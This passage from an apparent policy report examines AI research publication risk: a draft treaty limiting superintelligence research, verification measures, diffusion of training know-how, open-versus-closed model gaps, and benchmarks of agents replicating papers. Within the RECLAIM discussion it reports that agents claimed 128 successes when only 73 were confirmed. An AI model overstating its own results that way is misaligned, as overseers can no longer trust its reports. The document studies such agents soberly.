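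The most far-reaching proposal would stop some research before there was a paper to review. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. All four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Peter Barnett, who compiled the catalogue of pretraining innovations. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction, and the draft's severity depends on that belief.

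The treaty regulates computing power separately from ideas. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. These rules would keep large training runs out of reach regardless of what had been published.

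Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods would weaken the limits on chips. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, based on Ho and colleagues' work on algorithmic progress. If that continued for five years, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could do what takes 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute today. That is about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than California's threshold for a frontier model. Eventually consumer computers might be enough, and states would find those very hard to monitor.

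The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists training improvements that would significantly raise general-purpose models' abilities or dramatically cut the compute they need, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted work into *controlled* research, which states would monitor, and *prohibited* research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish.

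The definition thus covers many idea-limited results, including those that a small group could use. The definition would be hard to apply. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training without changing what the model can do, and the draft doesn't specify how large a saving counts as dramatic. Officials would often have to decide before anyone had tried a method at full scale. The division could redraw the boundary as it learned, but researchers would then have to follow a rule that kept changing.

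Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes nuclear weapon design information secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside government. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The scarcity of fissile material also helped make nuclear secrecy effective. Most of the knowledge that the AI treaty would restrict is already spread among private companies and universities.

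*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) considers how states could check that others are obeying limits on AI research. It deliberately leaves open which research to ban, and lists 28 measures that could help with any such ban. One is pre-publication review, in which researchers in high-risk fields would submit their results to inspectors, who might use an automatic classifier to speed up the check. Another would have these researchers register their plans before starting, which would mainly prevent accidental violations.

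Ideas that take few chips to develop would be the hardest to police, and they are also the ones a small group could most easily use. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than roughly eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Ideas that show their value only at scale need larger experiments, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

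Scher's partial answer is to check ideas again when somebody applies them. Inspectors would examine the code of training runs on monitored chips for methods that were not known before the ban. A group that discovered a better method on a few hidden chips would risk exposure if it used the method on a large cluster. The check could not catch a method so efficient that the hidden chips were enough.

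Inspection would also expose trade secrets, because the inspectors might come from a rival country. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, though the inspectors would need assurance that the system was reliable and had seen all the code. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective way to find secret projects. He cites as a model an American programme that pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

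Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier methods to 1–10% of its earlier level because most people and companies obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative. Some of the researchers who continued might publish openly out of conviction. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of forbidden nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same for AI. They might identify who wrote a forbidden preprint within a day, but by then other people would have read it.

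## Are tools, manuals and staff moves lowering the barrier?

A reviewer who approves an execution-limited paper assumes that most readers will remain unable to repeat the work. That assumption may stop being true, because shared software, training manuals and former employees can pass on the know-how that the paper leaves out. These sources don't provide chips, so a reader can gain the skill for a large training run and still be unable to afford one.

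### Software for splitting a model

In 2019, few engineers outside the largest companies could efficiently split a model across several GPUs. Nvidia's engineers described a method in *Megatron-LM* (2019) and released their program. In a large part of each transformer layer, the computer multiplies a table of numbers X by a table of parameters A, applies a simple function f to every result, and multiplies by a second table of parameters B:

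Z = f(XA)B

Megatron-LM cuts A into blocks of columns and B into blocks of rows. With two GPUs, the first holds A₁ and B₁, the second holds A₂ and B₂, and

Z = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU can compute its own term alone because f acts on each number separately. The GPUs exchange data only once, to add the two terms. Splitting A by rows instead would require them to add partial results before applying f. Attention splits in a similar way, so each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

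The program made the cuts for its users, so they did not have to derive any of this. By 2021 Nvidia's engineers had extended it to combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. OpenAI had not published the software behind GPT-3, and Cottier thinks Nvidia's engineers had to spend time filling that gap. A student who had rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high-school student could train such a model with the Megatron code and enough money.

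Both volunteers and well-staffed companies have reused the code. Meta used it for OPT-175B, EleutherAI for its 20-billion-parameter model, AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and the BigScience collaboration for BLOOM. More recently, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot used it for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

Cottier could not measure how much time the code saved. Sid Black of EleutherAI told him the code was very fast but frustrating to use and extend. Its core has 93,000 lines, and Hugging Face rates it as hard for beginners. TorchTitan, a newer program from PyTorch's developers, has a core of 7,000 lines but fewer features.

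### How each release helps the next group

Cottier calls the wider process a *diffusion cascade*. At first, one developer has a model that nobody else has the full knowledge or resources to build. Other groups then release tools, datasets, smaller models or research findings, and each release gives somebody else something they lacked.

EleutherAI copied many of GPT-3's published settings, which Cottier estimates shortened its project by about two weeks (zero to six). But it lacked a large enough collection of text and the code to prepare one, which he estimates delayed it by four weeks (one to ten). EleutherAI solved that problem by building the Pile without any funding, and then released it. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, which may have saved it more than a week.

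The cascade of releases helped followers more than leaders. Cottier was 90% confident that training code released a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers' next large models by no more than a month, because those developers had their own code. The releases provided know-how but not computing power. EleutherAI got its GPUs from CoreWeave, and BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with €3 million from two research agencies.

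Kimi K2 came out of a more recent cascade, in which Moonshot's engineers started from DeepSeek-V3's published design and used Nvidia's code. They tested some of their changes on a model with 3 billion parameters because running every test at full size would have cost too much. Hugging Face recommends starting from a proven design because other teams have already found and fixed many of its faults.

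A reviewer judging these releases one at a time would probably have cleared them all. Cottier suggests that a developer who wanted to slow a cascade would have to protect its training software, datasets and infrastructure details as well as the model.

### What do the training manuals write down?

Engineers at Hugging Face have published two long manuals. For *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, they ran more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs to measure training speed under different ways of dividing the work. They wrote it because strong models and reports about them were already public, but the code and techniques for coordinating many GPUs were much harder to find.

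*The Smol Training Playbook* follows in October 2025 with the full history of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. Lewis Tunstall, a member of the team, says in the summary of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that matter never appear in a final paper.

The manual lists the compute used outside the main run, which papers seldom report. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. Trial runs took another 115,200, and a restart and debugging took 46,080, so the extra work used 58% as much compute as the main run.

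It also explains why the team had to restart training after a trillion tokens. An error in the code for tensor parallelism had left half of the model's weights badly initialized. The loss curve looked normal, but the model's test scores were no better than those of its smaller predecessor at the same stage. The engineers noticed the problem only because they had kept the predecessor's intermediate scores. Readers learn to run tests early and to ask other developers for intermediate versions of their models.

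In Collins's terms, this is mostly relational knowledge, which the engineers could always have written down. The manual also teaches some of the judgement that Li and colleagues call somatic, such as which spikes in the loss matter, but its writers say they do not fully understand why training becomes unstable. They call training a skill learned by doing, and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year.

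Some of Hugging Face's advice holds only at the scale where the team learned it. The team tells readers that if a change hurts a small model, they can rule it out for a large one. This was reasonable for SmolLM3, because the trial models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. But a developer who followed the rule when preparing a much larger run could discard a compute-dependent advance, whose gain appears only at scale.

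Hardware failures are also less frequent at that size. At the rate Meta reported for its 100,000-GPU system, a run on 384 GPUs, the number used for SmolLM3, would stop about once every three days instead of every 18 minutes. The SmolLM3 team could handle failures that rare by hand. The team estimates in its manual that two or three people with enough compute could now train a model like Llama 3, which is plausible where somebody else maintains the cluster and the software is mature. The estimate is much weaker evidence that so few people could run 16,000 GPUs for the first time.

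### What do people take with them when they change jobs?

Employees carry unwritten know-how with them when they move between richer and poorer organisations, and they move in both directions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but also many who left universities for the richest companies. Higher pay draws researchers to the richest companies. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for prices.

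Meta made the most conspicuous hires of 2025, for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 7 April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it was still too early to judge the result. The next day, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model then available, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Meta had never released Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, so the new staff may have supplied something the company lacked. But Meta had also kept buying chips, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

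Public code can now replace some of the in-house software that staff lose access to when they leave a company. Former OpenAI staff launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and according to Hugging Face, the company built its training software by adapting the public codebase TorchTitan.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that some Chinese companies began building their own models only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many Chinese companies needed about six months to get close to the best open models. Chinese developers compete hard for one another's staff, which may have helped, but these companies could also read DeepSeek's reports and study its weights. Nobody seems to have compared companies that hired experienced people with similar ones that did not, so the separate effect of staff moves is unknown.

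### Bigger clusters and less disclosure

Know-how for moderate-sized training runs has spread, but the largest runs have grown. Meta's 2026 system has about a hundred times as many GPUs as the cluster it used to train OPT-175B less than five years earlier, and each chip is also faster. Epoch AI expects leading developers will soon have data centres that each contain millions of GPUs and cost tens of billions of dollars.

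Followers still spend far less on compute than leading companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Leading companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a follower with less compute can test fewer ideas. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If reading other developers' papers were enough to learn which ideas work, they could have skipped many of those experiments.

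The leading companies also disclose less. Nearly all the developers of GPT-3-like models that Cottier studied had published their models' design and main settings, but he was 70% confident that the top three developers would become more closed each year. By 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, listed estimates of training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta, which once published its OPT logbook, offers Muse Spark only through an online service.

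Other companies still publish. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, Baidu stopped keeping its models closed, although Alibaba has recently shown signs of becoming less open. Much of the detail about how to train last year's best kind of model is therefore public, but the details for this year's are not.

### Does the gap between open and closed models show how fast know-how spreads?

If know-how were spreading, open-weight models should be catching up with closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, they measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

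*How far behind are open models* compares when closed and open models first passed given scores, such as 40%, on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by much longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, which suggests that their developers train partly towards public tests. Some of the difference may come from outside companies that run open models imperfectly. The gap between open and closed models was smallest in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since.

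Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. They find that this time roughly halved from one era to the next.

| Measure | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
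| Epoch AI: closed model not significantly better | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| The same | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI: open model must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*: nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*: eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues: time to match the first reasoning model | 2024 to 2025 | 8.5 |
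| Cloutier and colleagues: time to match the first models built for agent work | 2025 to 2026 | 4.8 to 6 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*: cyber tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The halving is based on three eras, and other analysts might have chosen different models and tests. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at 4.3 months, because R1 passed several of the same scores in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put it at 8.5 months, because they counted until an updated R1 matched the model's overall score. They also admit they still prefer a closed model for daily work over an open one that beats it on their tests.

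Press reports tend to rely on the flattering numbers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) treated a new Moonshot model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks as a sign of how quickly their lead could shrink. Ten weeks before the model's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The later cyber figure in the table is at the short end of his range.

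None of these gaps measures know-how by itself. Suppose a model's ability depends on its developer's compute, C, multiplied by its efficiency, e, which is how much ability the developer gets from each unit of compute. The closed developer's advantage is then

R = (C_closed / C_open) · (e_closed / e_open)

If closed developers have five times the compute and are twice as efficient, R is 10. If open developers then learn everything closed developers know, but closed developers' compute grows to ten times theirs, R is still 10. The gap in months could stay the same even though the know-how barrier had disappeared.

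Efficiency does not measure know-how alone either, because developers can raise it by training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. It guesses that the method cuts the compute needed severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. A developer can copy a rival's ability without learning how the rival trained its model. The rival can prevent this copying by keeping its best model private, which would widen the gap without making anyone less skilled.

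The timing also suggests that open developers do more than read about new models and copy them. Epoch AI points out that a new training run might take three months even if a company knew exactly what to do on the day a rival's model appeared. The average gap is four months, which leaves little time to work out the method, so many open developers must already be working on similar ideas or training on the rival model's answers.

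### For whom has the barrier fallen?

Know-how has become much easier to get for groups that can pay for a few hundred GPUs. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate in Meta's OPT logbook, all the computing for SmolLM3 would cost about $1.1 million, including the failed start. A well-funded university group could now follow a tested recipe, use free software and check its progress against published scores, whereas in 2020 EleutherAI had to work out much of this for itself.

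Both parts of the barrier are now lower for companies with thousands of GPUs, as long as they aim slightly behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0. OpenAI had released GPT-5 less than six months earlier and, by a more speculative estimate, trained it with perhaps eleven times as much compute. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, 2,048 H100s could do Moonshot's run in about twelve weeks, for roughly $10 million at the same hourly rate. Experiments and salaries would add to that, and the comparison with GPT-5 leaves out any help from training on other models' answers.

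At the frontier, the resource barrier has risen. The know-how barrier may have risen too, because the public manuals cover runs of a few hundred GPUs, while the newest clusters have 100,000 or more.

People with only a few GPUs gain little from better training software. But they can download a model that somebody else has trained, and Hugging Face advises most readers of its manual to do so. The difficulty of building a model protects against misuse by these people only until a developer releases comparable weights, which takes three to ten months, judging by the gaps in the table.

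## Can AI agents supply the missing know-how?

Software and manuals still leave the reader to do the work. An AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps towards a goal, might do much of it. If agents could turn any paper into a working program, a reader would no longer need the skills the paper leaves out, and only a shortage of chips or data would keep a result execution-limited. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving agents published papers and checking what they can reproduce.

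### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. Each agent received a paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors, and had to write all the code itself. It could search the web but could not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It had one GPU and up to 12 hours. The team then ran the agent's program on a fresh machine, and a language model graded the outcome against a checklist the team had written with the paper's authors. Some items covered whether the code looked right, some whether it ran, and some whether its results matched the paper's. The score is the weighted share of items the agent passed.

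The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early. On an easier version that graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, so it was much better at writing plausible programs than at using them to reproduce a paper's results. The researchers also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent led at first but gained little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. They could use assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score does not measure what people can do unaided.

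Scores have risen since, though by less than on other tests. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 33.73% for the team's own system, which divides the work among several specialised agents. These agents keep their plans, logs and notes on failures in shared files, so that each can pick up where another stopped. Simpler agents running the same language model scored about 22%, and the system's score dropped by 6.41 points without the shared files. Much of the gain therefore came from better organisation rather than a better model. Chen's team allowed 24 hours and used a different model as grader, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the 21.0% from 2025.

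Scores varied widely between papers. GPT-5.5 scored 57.11% on one and 1.50% on another, so a reviewer can't tell from the average alone whether an agent could rebuild the paper under review.

### Giving agents the idea

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* comes closest to separating the idea from its execution. It is based on a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Within a year, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets the program that held one record and tries to match the speed of the next record. Its score is the share of the speed-up it recovers, as in the blind reproduction trial.

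The researchers tested agents without hints and with an outline of the new code, a description in ordinary prose, a short imitation of a research paper, or several of these together. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with the outline and 46% with all three hints. With only the imitation paper, it recovered 12 to 25%, depending on how it searched for solutions, which is hardly better than agents did without a hint. Going from prose to something close to code therefore helped most. Even with a full description of the change, the best agent missed more than half of the gain, so for agents of that generation these improvements were still partly execution-limited.

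DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried complicated changes and wrote faulty code. One record relied on a PyTorch feature that the models may not have seen in training, and giving them an article explaining it lowered their scores. Mistakes also built up when o3-mini had to start each task from its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

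These models are now old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 experiment on the same contest by the company Prime Intellect. By the company's own account, its agents beat a human baseline after a large automated search. Such a search tries a great many variations, which is practical only because each trial takes minutes.

### Where agents find what the paper leaves out

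Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge by where an agent could recover it, and they built a system that looks in each of those places. It finds cited papers with public code and sorts their parts into those it can reuse, must adapt or must write from scratch. It then runs the program, reads the errors and scores, and makes repairs. Finally, it consults notes on common practice, which it compiled by rebuilding 191 other papers.

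The team tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommending products, forecasting time series and learning from networks. They measured the gap between the rebuilt program's results and those of the authors' code:

gap = |official − rebuilt| / max(official, rebuilt)

The average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system. It ranged from 3.27% for long-term forecasting to 25.44% for spotting anomalies.

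The researchers removed one part of the system at a time to see which source of know-how mattered most. On the recommendation papers, the full system's gap was 10.77%. The gap rose to 21.77% when the system did not analyse how to reuse the cited papers' code, and to 36.88% without the notes on common practice. It rose most, to 49.55%, when the system could not run its program and make repairs, so agents depend heavily on quick feedback.

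Two of the findings affect how much a laboratory can protect by withholding code. For the recommendation and forecasting papers, over 70% of the first draft came from the code of related papers, so withholding a program may protect little if the work it builds on is public. The notes on common practice also helped other language models, including models larger than the one that wrote them. Copying such notes is much faster than training a colleague, which takes an experienced engineer months.

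However, an agent can have a small gap without reproducing any of a paper's improvement. If the standard method scores 76 on a test and the paper's new method scores 80, an agent that rebuilt only the standard method would have a gap of 5%, which is smaller than the system's average. Li's team partly addressed this problem by asking experts to rate how faithful the code was to the papers. The experts gave it an average of 8.49 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for the best earlier system.

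### How much does released code help?

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released. An agent succeeded on a paper only if an experiment it ran itself produced a number chosen in advance, within a tolerance. Where the authors had released code, data and weights, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% where the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% where the code was missing.

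Computing power did not limit the agents, which used only 18% of a total budget that allowed up to 96 hours on an H100 for each paper. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Of the 73 successful attempts, at least 58 had run the authors' own program. Agents also overestimated their success, claiming it 128 times, compared with the 73 that the grading model confirmed.

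An attempt cost about $12 on average, so a reader could make many. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, for about $120. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that fails on a paper once will often fail on it again, and the 15% is a share of papers rather than the chance of success on any given one. The reader would also have to recognise the successful attempt, though comparing results with the number printed in the paper would help.

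The team tested four models once on each paper and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The strongest of the four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is an open model that runs on a single server with four older AMD accelerators. Anyone with such a server could therefore run an agent like this without any company monitoring it.

Results on other tests vary widely with how much preparation has been done for the agent. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun released code, and includes only papers whose code works. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, reports that the best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, after which the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. The much lower rate in RECLAIM, even with everything released, probably reflects both weaker models and the untidy code that researchers publish.

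Outside machine learning, even the newest agents seldom fully reproduce a paper's results. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) contains 93 tasks, mostly simulations in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Experts had checked that each could be done with the software and time provided. The ten systems tested included ones running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The best system fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any system, though the best average score for partial progress was 59%. The agents could often build and run a simulation but then failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim.

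Developers can also train agents to replicate papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a version of the language model Qwen trained to do this. It beat Claude and OpenAI's Codex on 73% of tasks like those it had practised on, and it also got better at replicating papers from fields it had not practised on. If developers train agents for replication, the agents may therefore improve at it faster than general progress in language models would suggest.

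### Good engineering and poor judgement

The companies that build the agents report faster progress than most of these tests show. Anthropic reports that, on a task of speeding up the code for training a small language model, its models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Both claims rest on the companies' own measurements. As a reason for caution about such claims, Kirgis's team points out that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this.

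Speeding up a program is also the kind of task that suits agents best, because they can measure whether each attempt worked. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that lacks such a measure. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two teams' unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the language model and rented GPUs, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

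The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

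The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but they tested them on small, hand-made datasets, got poor results and gave up too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

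Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. If the finding holds, it matters for publication. A good paper gives which idea worked, how well, and on what data, which is what an agent lacks if it can do the engineering but can't tell which idea is worth pursuing. For a reader with such an agent, the paper's result may be close to idea-limited. The low success rates in RECLAIM suggest that this is not yet true of most papers for weaker agents.

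### What nobody has tested

All of these tests are tiny compared with the training of a leading model.

| Test | What the agent received | Hardware or budget | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, with later scores from Chen and colleagues | Paper and authors' clarifications | One GPU, 12 or 24 hours | 33.73% of the checklist |
| *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* | Working program and hints | Eight H100s, up to 20 hours | 46% of the speed-up |
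| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and whatever its authors released | Up to 96 H100-hours | 41% of papers with everything released, 15% without code |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Paper, task description and scientific software | 4 to 72 hours | 14% of tasks fully reproduced |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question only | Six days, hundreds of GPU-hours | Both papers rejected |

Based on the training speed Meta reported, its largest Llama 3 model took about 26 million H100-hours to train, more than 250,000 times the largest compute budget in RECLAIM. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent manages a training run on thousands of chips.

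Agents will probably do worse there. Their main strength is trying something, reading the result and trying again. In the speedrunning test, an agent could make about 20 attempts of up to an hour each. Feedback from the largest runs comes far more slowly, as it did for the engineers of Marin and OPT. Errors are also expensive. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 16,384 GPUs cost nearly $1 million a day, so a day spent on a wrong diagnosis would cost as much as 80,000 average attempts in RECLAIM. An agent that reports success without checking would be especially dangerous on a large cluster, where some chips miscalculate without giving an error message.

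On the other hand, agents are well suited to some of the work on a large cluster, such as watching thousands of logs at once and restarting failed jobs at any hour. The public logbooks from OPT and Marin would allow an easy partial test of an agent's judgment. A researcher could show an agent the record up to the point where the loss diverged and ask what to do next. However, the agent might have read the logbook during training, and nobody knows whether the repairs the engineers did not try would have worked.

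Only a company that owns such a cluster can run the full test, and it has commercial reasons to keep the result private. Its agents can read its internal code and the logs of earlier runs, so even a published success would show little about what an outsider's agent could do with only the paper.

Agents do not supply chips either. The chance p that a group can use a published result is roughly

p = r · k

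where r is the chance that the group can get the hardware and data, and k is the chance that it can do the work once it has them. Suppose agents raise k from 0.1 to 0.6. For a company that can easily rent 2,000 GPUs (r = 0.8), p rises from 0.08 to 0.48. For a small criminal group that almost certainly can't (r = 0.01), it rises from 0.001 to 0.006. In that example agents help most the groups that have money but little experience, which are also the groups for which an execution-limited paper looked safest. The exception is when agents find ways to do the same job with less hardware, as the contestants did with GPT-2.

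### How a paper's hazard changes over the years

A reviewer judges a paper once, but readers can still use it years later, when better AI agents may have turned an execution-limited result into an idea-limited one for them. The relevant harm is therefore the harm the paper adds over all the years in which somebody might use it.

Better agents can also lower that harm, n · m · h · (p − q). They raise p because more readers can carry out what they read, but they may also raise q because more people could get the result without the paper. The agents in Kirgis's experiment proposed hypotheses close to the authors' own when given the question. *NatureBench* (2026) describes FIRE-Bench, a test that asks agents to rediscover established findings from broad questions drawn from machine-learning papers. This comes close to measuring q directly.

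An invented example shows how much the outcomes can differ. Suppose a paper describes a training method that needs a few hundred GPUs, which a funded group can rent, and considerable skill, which most such groups lack. As in the earlier example, two of these groups would misuse the method, but here each would do 50 units of harm in every year it can use it. The added harm in a year is then 100 · (p − q). In the first case, agents learn to carry out published methods but seldom discover methods themselves. In the second, they get better at both.

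| Year | p | q if agents only carry out methods | Added harm | q if agents also rediscover them | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 13 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 35 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 55 | 0.62 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 65 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Total | | | 173 | | 19 |

A reviewer who assumed that every year would be like the first would expect 25 units over five years. The true figure is about seven times as high in the first case and lower in the second. Both cases have the same p, so a reviewer who forecasts only how well agents will reproduce papers cannot tell them apart.

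The evidence so far is closer to the first case. Agents given a working program, or a paper with its code, do much better than agents given only a question, and the weakness Kirgis's team found was in deciding which ideas to believe. But where a program can score each attempt automatically, as in the speedrunning contest, agents can search for improvements without understanding why they work. They are therefore much more likely to rediscover a training trick whose benefit shows up in a ten-minute run than one that needs a month on a large cluster. For the second kind, the hard part is getting the experiment's result, which an agent can't guess.

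For an idea-limited result, p is already high, so better agents can raise it only a little, while q has plenty of room to rise. For a result that is execution-limited because of missing skill, p has the most room to rise. In the earlier example, p − q was 0.60 for the prompting trick, which added 60 units of harm a year through funded groups. If agents became able to find such tricks unaided and raised q by 0.40, the trick would add only 20 units a year. If they learned only to follow instructions, the trick would still add 60, and by the fifth year the training method that looked safe would add 65.
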